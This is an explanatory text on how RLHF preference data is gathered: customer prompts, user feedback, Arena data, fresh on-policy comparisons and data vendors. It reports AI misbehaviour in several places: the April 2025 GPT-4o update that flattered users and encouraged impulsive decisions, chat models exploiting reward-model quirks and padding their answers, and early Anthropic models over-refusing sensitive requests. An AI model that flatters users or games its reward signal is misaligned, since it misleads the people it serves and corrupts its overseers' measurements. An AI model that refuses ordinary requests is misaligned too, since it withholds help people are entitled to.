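A saboteur who chose randomly on half of their tasks and deliberately chose badly on the rest would be easy to catch, because they would agree with ordinary labelers only about 38% of the time. If they sabotaged only one task in five this way, their agreement rate would be about 66%, compared with 73% for honest labelers. On 100 shared comparisons, about 7% of honest labelers would score that low by chance. In a workforce of 10,000, that is about 700 people, so the agreement rate alone would not identify the saboteur.

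## Where do the prompts come from, and why does real user traffic matter?

Labelers can compare only the answers a developer shows them, so the choice of prompts determines what the reward model learns about. If labelers see only trivia questions, the reward model gets no data on cover letters. Anthropic and Meta had workers make up their own requests. OpenAI also started with invented prompts, but it had paying customers whose requests it could use.

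### How OpenAI got its first prompts

Customers seldom typed instructions into GPT-3. They mostly wrote prompts designed for a model that continues text, which were a poor source of requests for a model meant to follow orders. So, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI asked its labelers to write the first prompts, in three styles:

- **Plain.** The labeler made up any task, as long as the tasks varied.
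- **Few-shot.** The labeler wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative.
- **User-based.** The labeler wrote a prompt to fit a use that someone had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could turn one few-shot prompt into several training examples. From an instruction with five labeled tweets, it could make five examples, each asking for one tweet's label and showing the other four as a guide. The number of labeler-written prompts therefore overstates how many separate tasks the labelers came up with.

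OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on written answers and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. Customers sent this model instructions because it could follow them. OpenAI's counts of training prompts show how quickly these instructions replaced the invented prompts.

| Training stage | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
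| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

In the supervised data, the median labeler-written prompt was 324 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the median customer prompt was 67. Worked examples in the labeler-written prompts probably account for most of the difference.

OpenAI also limited which customer prompts it used. It took only prompts that customers typed into the Playground, and none from the finished applications they had built on its models. It dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and used at most about 200 from any one customer. The paper's main text applies this cap to each user, while its appendix applies it to each organization. Few customers came near the cap, since those in the reward model's training data contributed 5.35 prompts on average,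 which implies about 5,000 customers. The cap mattered for heavy users, who might otherwise have filled the data with variations on one template.

Whenever customers used an InstructGPT model on the Playground, OpenAI showed them a notice about training on their data. It filtered prompts containing personal information out of the training set. It also kept each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that a model couldn't do well on the test by learning one customer's habits.

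A rival could have copied these rules from the paper, but not the several thousand people willing to try an unfinished model.

### What customers asked for

Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by use. The examples below paraphrase ones that OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

| Use | Share | Median length (tokens) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% | 52 | Write a story about a bear who visits the beach |
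| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Play a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
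| Answering from a supplied text | 2.6% | 166 | State the moral of this short story |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | A prompt that reads only "start with where" |

Of the prompts that contractors checked for explicit conditions and ambiguity, about 26% set an explicit condition, such as a length limit, and about 8% were ambiguous. At least 96% were in English. A team planning its prompts without real user traffic would probably not have guessed these proportions.

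The table describes people who signed up to experiment with a developer tool before ChatGPT existed. It was good evidence of what those customers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what hundreds of millions of people later asked a free chatbot.

### Customer requests and academic instructions

One OpenAI experiment bears on the value of these prompts. Academic researchers had already reworded existing language tests into large sets of instructions, for example by showing a film review and asking whether it is positive. OpenAI trained copies of its largest GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. It then compared these copies with its own models on customers' prompts.

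Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 points each). The researchers offered two explanations. First, academic datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard for these datasets to match the variety of what real users ask.

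InstructGPT had another advantage, since it had gone through reinforcement learning on human comparisons and the other two models had not, so OpenAI's model trained only on written answers is a closer match. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to that model's 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The researchers call the academic models "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap. OpenAI's model did better after training on around 13,000 examples with answers written by labelers than the academic models did after training on a million examples.

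But labelers had written 89% of the prompts in those 13,000 examples, so the result provides little evidence about the value of customers' requests in particular. It could equally reflect the careful answers or the invented prompts' similarity to everyday tasks. The comparison also favored OpenAI's models because OpenAI's own labelers judged it and the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts.

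The paper doesn't report a clean test, which would train two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using labelers' prompts and the other customers'. Anthropic and Meta both built popular assistants on made-up requests, so customer traffic can't have been essential in 2022 and 2023. It may still have saved OpenAI from guessing at the mix of prompts.

### What a running product supplies

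ChatGPT's launch gave OpenAI many more prompts and two kinds of user feedback. Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, and ChatGPT occasionally shows them two answers to the same request and asks them to pick one.

When a user chooses between two side-by-side responses, OpenAI gets ordinary preference data without paying a labeler. The user also doesn't have to guess what the request meant. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, add that users often know more about their subject than a hired labeler.

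A thumbs-up is harder to use because it rates one answer without a rejected answer to compare it with, so the formula for paired comparisons doesn't directly apply. A developer can instead train a model to predict whether an answer will earn a thumbs-up, and use the prediction as an additional score. Users who click may also differ from those who don't.

A company can also see from its traffic when people start using its model differently. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. An outsider relying on the InstructGPT table of uses could not have noticed this change.

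### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote that account to explain a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI trains its chat models to score well on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

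Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer points out the flaw and scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering answer calls the plan brilliant and scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.25, the honest answer wins by 1.05 to 0.85. At a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer wins by 1.35 to 1.15, even though the guidelines, the labelers and the primary reward model are the same.

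OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Some experienced staff who tested the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the automated tests and the user trial instead, and later called that "the wrong call".

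By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in live use. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch.

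This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company has not published the weights or an experiment retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said memory worsened the flattery in some cases. Labelers also favor agreeable answers, so thumbs data can only be part of the explanation.

The episode is still some of the clearest evidence that using traffic well takes skill. OpenAI had more user feedback than almost anyone, but its tests couldn't show how much weight that feedback deserved. The staff who felt something was wrong had learned what the company considered good behavior by working with its models, and a rival could not have learned this from a document. But some of them worried more about tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI didn't say how often similar unease had turned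 out to be groundless.

### Paying people to read users' chats

A company can also pay labelers to judge answers to its users' real requests. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT and does it in Project Lily, the review of ChatGPT conversations that Cox reported in September 2026. Project Lily's reviewers watch for flattery, the main fault of ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

Reviewers choose a task from a dashboard and see a real prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They summarize the user's request before rating any answers, which makes them settle on one interpretation. A summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user sometimes appears above the prompt. It includes earlier uses of the chatbot and, in some cases, where the person may live.

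This context probably improves the ratings, since the best reply to "should I take the job?" depends on who is asking. But the context also makes the user easier to identify. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter misses some details, especially in short texts. Reviewers are instructed to report any personal information they come across. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself.

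Hundreds of contractors can read only a tiny fraction of what more than 900 million people type, and how OpenAI picks that fraction matters as much as the ratings. OpenAI has published much less about this selection than about the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

The setting that allows this use is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts, according to IBTimes Australia's summary of Cox's findings. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their chats, and later pointed to a help page that mentions human review. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but far less prominently than it did with InstructGPT, when customers saw a notice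 each time they used the model.

Other companies do similar work. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors on projects to personalize its AI may see certain personal information, but that the company intentionally limits what they see.

Before it changed its policy in August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by October 8 whether it could train on their new and resumed conversations, including coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not, and it doesn't use deleted conversations for later training. The change didn't apply to business,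 government, education or API customers.

Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless the user disables it. In 2026 Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve Claude, but only for users who have opted in through the setting. Anthropic and Wheeler are describing the same setting, and whose description is fairer depends on how many users made a real decision when the pop-up appeared.

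Anthropic said the chats would help with skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning, but did not say whether labelers would compare answers to prompts from them. In 2022 it had relied on requests that workers invented. It now wanted its customers' real ones, which suggests that it saw something in them that it couldn't easily buy. Neither company uses its business customers' work by default, so even the owners of the largest chat products have only a partial view of what people use them for.

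### What outsiders used instead

Researchers without a product have relied mainly on four public sources of chat data.

| Source | Who typed the prompts | Human choice between answers? |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to publish a conversation | No |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to free sites for trying out chat models | No |
| WildChat | People who got free ChatGPT access and agreed to have their chats published | No |
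| Arena votes | Visitors who compare two unnamed models | Yes |

Each group differs from a company's ordinary users. People publish conversations that are funny, impressive or useful to others, so ShareGPT probably has too few dull requests and very few private ones. Visitors to a free demonstration site often want to test a model, and may type riddles or try to make it misbehave. WildChat probably comes closest to everyday use, because its contributors wanted ChatGPT's help. But they knew researchers would publish what they typed, so someone seeking advice about a divorce might well go elsewhere.

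The first three sources provide prompts and answers but no record of which answer a person preferred. A small team could take the prompts, generate new answers and pay labelers to compare them. This solves the problem of finding varied requests, but the other costs remain.

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, supplies judgments as well as prompts. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for one. Arena uses the votes to rank models. Developers whose models appear on the site can also learn from the prompts and votes.

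*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that the two providers with the most Arena data had received 19.2% and 20.4% of it, and that proprietary models together accounted for 61.4%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of them. Either way, most of this substitute for user traffic went to companies that sell access to their models, some of which already had plenty of users.

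### Does training on Arena data help?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested how useful Arena data is for training. The researchers fine-tuned the same model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 English prompts from Arena.

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
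|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the model caught up with Meta's. But the gains didn't carry over to broader tests. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to suit Arena's prompts and judges without improving in general.

The site's operators argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment doesn't show that a developer could climb the real leaderboard this way, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model instead of by human votes. The researchers had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that ArenaHard's rankings of models correlate at 98.6% with the rankings from human votes.

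That correlation weakens Arena's objection but doesn't remove it. A test can rank existing models in the same order as voters do and still overrate a model trained on data from the same source. For example, the model might pick up habits that the AI judge rates more highly than people do. Running the three versions on the live site would have settled the question. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data raises ArenaHard scores, but it only suggests that the training would also win more votes.

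The organizers also defended developers' access to the data. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) summarizes their argument as being that access helps companies optimize for the preferences of millions of people. Dominguez-Olmedo proposed that Arena release all its data, which would give smaller developers the same access. The release would also make the leaderboard easier to train for, and he thought that might force people to ask whether they cared who was at the top.

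Training on prompts like those in the test helped a great deal, which fits with OpenAI's results against FLAN and T0. In both experiments, models did better when their training prompts resembled the test prompts, so a newcomer whose product will serve accountants shouldn't expect much from training on the puzzles that Arena's visitors submit.

### Ordinary users as labelers

A company with a product could in principle train on its users' side-by-side choices instead of using contractors, but the quality of those choices is a problem. Users have no contract or training, and some will click either answer just to dismiss the question. The company also can't easily check users' judgments the way developers check labelers', by inserting test questions into the conversation or asking the same question twice.

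Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. People who read the answers should pick the stronger model's more often, and people who click at random should pick it half the time. The researchers write this as

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

Here μ is how often fully attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and a random clicker 50%. A standard statistical procedure estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from their votes, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The company then trains only on the votes of attentive users.

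Votes alone can't determine both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that the company knows μ, which its staff could estimate by judging a few tens of comparisons. With only 30 comparisons and a true value of 0.7, the estimate could easily be off by 0.1.

The method also needs many votes from each person. Suppose μ is 0.7 and the company keeps anyone who picked the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20. It would keep about 89% of fully attentive users and 25% of random clickers. With 100 votes each and a cutoff of 60, it would keep about 99% of the attentive users and 3% of the clickers, but few people are likely to answer 100 such questions.

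Cai and Li report that in their numerical experiments the procedure captured users' behavior and that filtering the votes improved the trained model. Their main analysis assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. If someone asks only simple questions that both models answer well, their votes will split evenly, so the filter will classify that person as careless. They suggest grouping similar users, or taking the prompts into account, to reduce this problem.

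Their filter would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. A user who reads both answers and enjoys flattery is attentive by this measure, and if the stronger model is also more flattering, that user will get one of the highest scores.

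## Why collect new comparisons each time the model changes?

A reward model is less accurate on answers unlike the ones people compared, and RLHF moves the chat model toward such answers. RLHF also favors the answers that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too high.

The usual remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model being trained or a close predecessor. Comparisons between other models' answers are called off-policy.

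### A reward model that has seen only weak answers

Suppose an early chat model answers "How do I descale a kettle?" in 20 to 100 words. The short answers leave out useful details, such as how much vinegar to use, so labelers usually prefer the longer of two answers, picking an 80-word answer over a 40-word one 77% of the time. A reward model that only counts words can match this rate by giving 0.03 points per word, which puts the two answers 1.2 points apart. The formula for paired comparisons converts that gap to 77%.

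After some training, the chat model writes better answers. One gives complete instructions in 150 words. Another gives the same instructions but adds a history of the kettle and runs to 300 words. The reward model scores the padded answer 4.5 points higher, but most labelers would choose the shorter one.

| Pair of answers | Reward model's prediction for the longer one | Labelers who would choose it |
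|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 words, early model | 77% | 77% |
| 150 and 300 words, improved model | 99% | 20% |

Ten thousand more comparisons between the early answers would only confirm the rule of 0.03 points per word, while training would favor 400-word answers, then 500-word ones. Real reward models are large neural networks that can learn that detail helps up to a point, but they need comparisons between long answers to learn where that point is.

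According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly will learn the best fit for the answers in its training data, which may be a poor fit for the answers the chat model writes later. So even with unlimited comparisons of the old answers and unlimited reinforcement learning, a developer may not end up with the best chat model.

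Anthropic had a similar problem with harmful requests. At an earlier stage of its 2022 project, many of its models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that these models' harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the range covered by the comparison data, which contained few examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

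Researchers also measured when a reward model's scores stop being trustworthy. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a chat model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting its quirks. The test probably understates the problem, because the same workers judged the same models in both halves, so the two reward models could share mistakes.

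### Anthropic's five weeks of new models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes comparing answers and training on the results as steps that can be repeated indefinitely. Only some of InstructGPT's comparisons involved models already trained with RLHF, and OpenAI didn't publish the proportion or measure what those comparisons added. InstructGPT's success suggests that a developer can improve a model substantially before it needs many rounds.

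Anthropic did more to test the idea. It collected its comparisons in three stages, with better answers at each.

| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model that had not been through RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
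| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Accuracy fell because good answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues expected reward models to be least reliable at high scores for this reason and because the early data contained few very good answers.

In each online round, Anthropic trained the best chat model it could and had workers compare its answers. It added these comparisons to all its earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and then trained a new chat model. RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, so Anthropic had workers use several versions of the model at once. This kept some variety in the data and let the researchers see which version people liked best.

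Workers clearly preferred the online models to those trained only on comparisons from the first two stages. But the online models had also learned from about 20% more comparisons and had better training settings. So the researchers ran a controlled test of two chat models, both trained only for helpfulness with the same settings. One learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other from a mixture of about 15,000 from each stage. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, although the paper gives the size of the gain only in a chart.

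This is probably the best public evidence from human labelers that fresh comparisons help, but it has three weaknesses. The mixture included the rejection-sampling data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. The two runs also used different prompts in the reinforcement learning step, since each took them from its own comparisons. Anthropic's pool of workers also changed during the project, and the researchers think it probably got better, so some of the benefit of newer comparisons may have come from better labelers.

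Fresh data only partly solved the problem. The online models improved a great deal, but workers' ratings of them still didn't match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the chat model's answers moving away from the training data.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Touvron and colleagues at Meta considered it important to gather comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning. They collected comparisons weekly and trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5.

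Meta changed the randomness of the model's word choice to make the two answers to each prompt more varied. It also included the previous version alongside the new one in the next round of labeling, so labelers' ordinary choices showed whether the new version had become worse, at no extra cost.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average length of an example, in tokens | Average length of an answer, in tokens |
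|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 259 |

Batches grew because Meta added labelers and because existing ones got faster with practice. Meta collected 20% of the comparisons in the first seven weeks and 45% in the last three. A newcomer who spread the same budget evenly over 14 weeks would have spent much more of it on answers from early, weak models.

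Meta also made the task harder over time. Labelers began with fairly simple prompts, then moved on to more complex ones and to skills the model lacked, and Meta deliberately collected more long conversations. To check that the prompts had become harder, the researchers used a reward model to score answers to each batch's prompts. The median and highest scores both fell in later batches. This evidence is indirect because it assumes the reward model's scores are comparable across batches.

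As the models improved, labelers marked a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". Such near-ties carry little information, so the average comparison was becoming less informative while Meta was collecting far more comparisons.

### How good was Meta's reward model?

The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and measured how often different reward models predicted the labelers' choices. They included two public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project, and also asked GPT-4 to pick the better answer.

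| Judge | Meta's helpfulness test | Meta's safety test | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | Not reported |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% |

On Meta's helpfulness test, the public reward models scored close to the 50% that guessing gets, though they did reasonably well on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 beat them on Meta's tests without special training for the task.

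Meta's reward models had an advantage because their training data came from the same labelers, guidelines and chat models as the test data. The results fit the theory that a reward model works best on answers like those it learned from, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from the chat models and how much from the labelers and their instructions.

Many of the pairs were close, which helps explain why even 63.2% looks low. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of choices when labelers had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chat model.

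The reward model's accuracy rose as Meta added each week's data, and it had not leveled off by the last batch. Larger reward models also did better. The rising accuracy is good evidence that collecting more than a million comparisons was worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for collecting new ones as the model changes, because every batch added both more data and newer answers. A million comparisons from the first week's model might have improved accuracy about as much, or much less.

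The chat model improved too. By V3 it beat ChatGPT more than half the time according to Meta's own reward models, and the final version won over 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge. Human raters favored it less strongly. They preferred the final model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves about 32.5% for ChatGPT. Meta didn't publish a version trained without the later batches, and it added a second training algorithm after V4, so we can't credit all the gains to new comparisons.

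Up to V3, Meta fine-tuned each version only on answers sampled from the version before it, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems as a result. The researchers said that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but they gave no figures. They also kept public comparisons in the reward model's training data because they saw no sign of harm and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

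### Pairs, strengths and edits in Llama 3

Meta repeated the cycle six times for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company gave labelers several models after each round, and two different ones answered each prompt. Some models were stronger in particular areas. For example, Meta used a separately trained coding version to collect better data on programming.

Labelers marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For some prompts, they then improved it by editing the text or telling the model what to fix. In the kettle example, a labeler might choose the 150-word answer and add a warning to unplug the kettle first. The edited answer would rank first, the original 150-word answer second and the padded one last. The edited answer stays close to what the model already writes but includes something the model left out.

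Meta trained only on pairs that labelers had marked "significantly better" or "better". This discarded more of the scale than Anthropic had, since Anthropic dropped only the weakest preferences. Meta had enough data to do this, and the discarded pairs were probably the noisiest.

Meta trained its reward model on every comparison collected so far, but mainly used the most recent batches to train the chat model itself with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model to make chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Meta favored recent batches because they were closer to what the current model would write, and DPO has little effect if the current model would never have written the rejected answer.

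As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave labelers more complex prompts aimed at its remaining weaknesses. Prompts averaged 44.5 tokens, up from 31.4 for Llama 2, and answers averaged 284 tokens, up from 234. About 82% of the comparisons were general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tools. The schedule and the form are easy to copy from the report, but it takes judgment to work out after each round where the model is still weak and which prompts will expose it, and Meta summarizes that part in one sentence.

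### Does the data have to come from the current model?

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "on-policy" loosely to mean data from the current family of models. Lambert considers such data important but concedes that the need for it is "not well documented". Part of his evidence is that Anthropic and Meta trained in several stages. These successful companies may have had good reasons to do this, but they also had more money and data than most.

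Researchers have since tested the claim more directly, mostly using DPO on fairly small models, with a reward model instead of human labelers choosing the better answer. These experiments help show where answers should come from, but not how a reward model loses accuracy during RLHF or how labelers handle near-ties.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that training on the model's own answers as it changed worked clearly better than training on fixed data. Neither the range nor the quality of the answers in the fixed data convincingly explained the gap. Models trained on fixed data became better at telling good answers from bad ones but were worse at writing good ones.

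In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) varied only the source of the answers. They took 60,000 prompts from a public collection that included two answers to each, drawn from a pool of models, and also had the model they were training write its own answers. Then they tuned it on the collection's answers, its own answers, or an equal mixture, using the same number of pairs each time. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that uses a language model as judge and adjusts for length.

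| Model | Before tuning | Borrowed answers | Own answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised version | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |

Overall, it hardly mattered whether the answers were borrowed, but it did for some tasks. Training the Llama model on its own answers did better by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, while borrowed answers did better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in recommendations. These smaller gaps could be noise, since each category covers only part of the test.

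A model's own answers may help more in mathematics because they contain its mistakes. If a model keeps dropping minus signs, comparisons between another model's solutions may never show that error. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a fixed set of comparisons can leave such failures largely uncorrected. Variety probably matters more in creative writing, where a model's own answers often begin the same way.

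### When borrowed answers work

The state of the model also matters. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, trying every order of the model's own answers and borrowed ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in AlpacaEval win rate after one round.

| Model | Own answers | Borrowed answers | Best order over two rounds |
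|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +9.45 | +3.14 | Own, then own |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised version | +5.58 | +12.65 | Borrowed, then own |
| Phi-2 | −1.60 | +0.16 | Borrowed, then borrowed |

The Llama model, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, gained three times as much from its own answers as from borrowed ones. Zephyr, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning, gained more from borrowed answers in the first round. In the second round, its own answers added 12.51 points, while more borrowed ones added only 3.00. Phi-2 barely improved with any answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied examples while it is first learning what people prefer, and high-quality ones afterward.

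*InCo-DPO* (2025) found much the same pattern. Mistral's base model learned more from the answers of a far stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, did worse when trained on another model's answers than on their own. Perhaps a weak model's own answers are too poor to teach it much, so a better model's answers help it more even if they are unfamiliar.

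Studies differ on how much a tuned model gains from its own answers. Sun and colleagues measured a 6.3-point advantage for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while Li and Khashabi found none for its close successor. Both took their prompts from the same collection and used the same test, but they labeled the answers with different reward models, which may partly explain the difference. If so, how the answers are judged can matter as much as where they come from.

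*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that every training method it tested did better with the model's own answers. The models also became wordier, because the reward model that picked the winners favored longer answers. Collecting new answers doesn't correct a bias in the judge that compares them.

*CroCo* (2026) makes a strong case, across several languages, for training a model on its own answers. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. When it trained on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The researchers conclude that the source of the answers matters, not their quality. That seems too strong for this experiment, since aya-3B is a third of the size and may have written worse answers. However, its answers were good enough to improve aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings.

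*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows, however, that preference tuning can work even when the chosen answer is poor, because the model learns from how it differs from the rejected one. The 80-word kettle answer is mediocre, but comparing it with the 40-word one still teaches a model to mention how much vinegar to use. This is a reason to keep old comparisons even after the chat model can write better answers than the ones they contain.

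### Cheaper ways to stay current

Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training is expensive because a person or a reward model has to keep judging new answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of answers from the current model before training starts or resumes and mixes it with existing data. Li and Khashabi's results suggest that such a mixture may even work better than the model's own answers alone.

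Another approach is to update the reward model without new human judgments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on older comparisons and keeps adapting it to the chat model's current answers during RLHF. Training went faster, and the resulting model did better on a separate test. But methods like this can only carry over preferences that people expressed about the old answers, so if nobody judged a padded answer, the reward model can't learn that people dislike padding.

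Public human preference data usually comes from a mixture of models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, compares answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A newcomer whose model has just been through supervised fine-tuning could reasonably start with such data, as Meta did with older public data while it waited for its own. The experiments on Zephyr suggest that by the second round it would do better to buy comparisons between its own model's answers, at least if it wants the model to be good at mathematics or code.

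## What do data vendors know, and what is it like to buy from them?

A newcomer that wants comparisons between its own model's answers usually has to buy them from a data vendor. The vendor recruits labelers, teaches them the customer's guidelines, checks their work and divides their hours among several customers' projects.

### What the vendor does

Large vendors often recruit under other names. According to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Scale AI runs Outlier for language work and Remotasks for images, while Surge AI runs DataAnnotation. People who sign up may not know at first which AI company will use their work. Lambert quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Scale flew dozens of its top contractors to Austin and Jacksonville to spend several days rating answers and writing essays. A contractor who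 went to Austin said about 50 people there had worked on a project they learned was for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

OpenAI's early experience suggests that Scale might pay for the flights because it could find labelers but needed the customer to teach them. In 2019, OpenAI left the training to Scale. After OpenAI took over much of that training, labelers agreed with its researchers more often.

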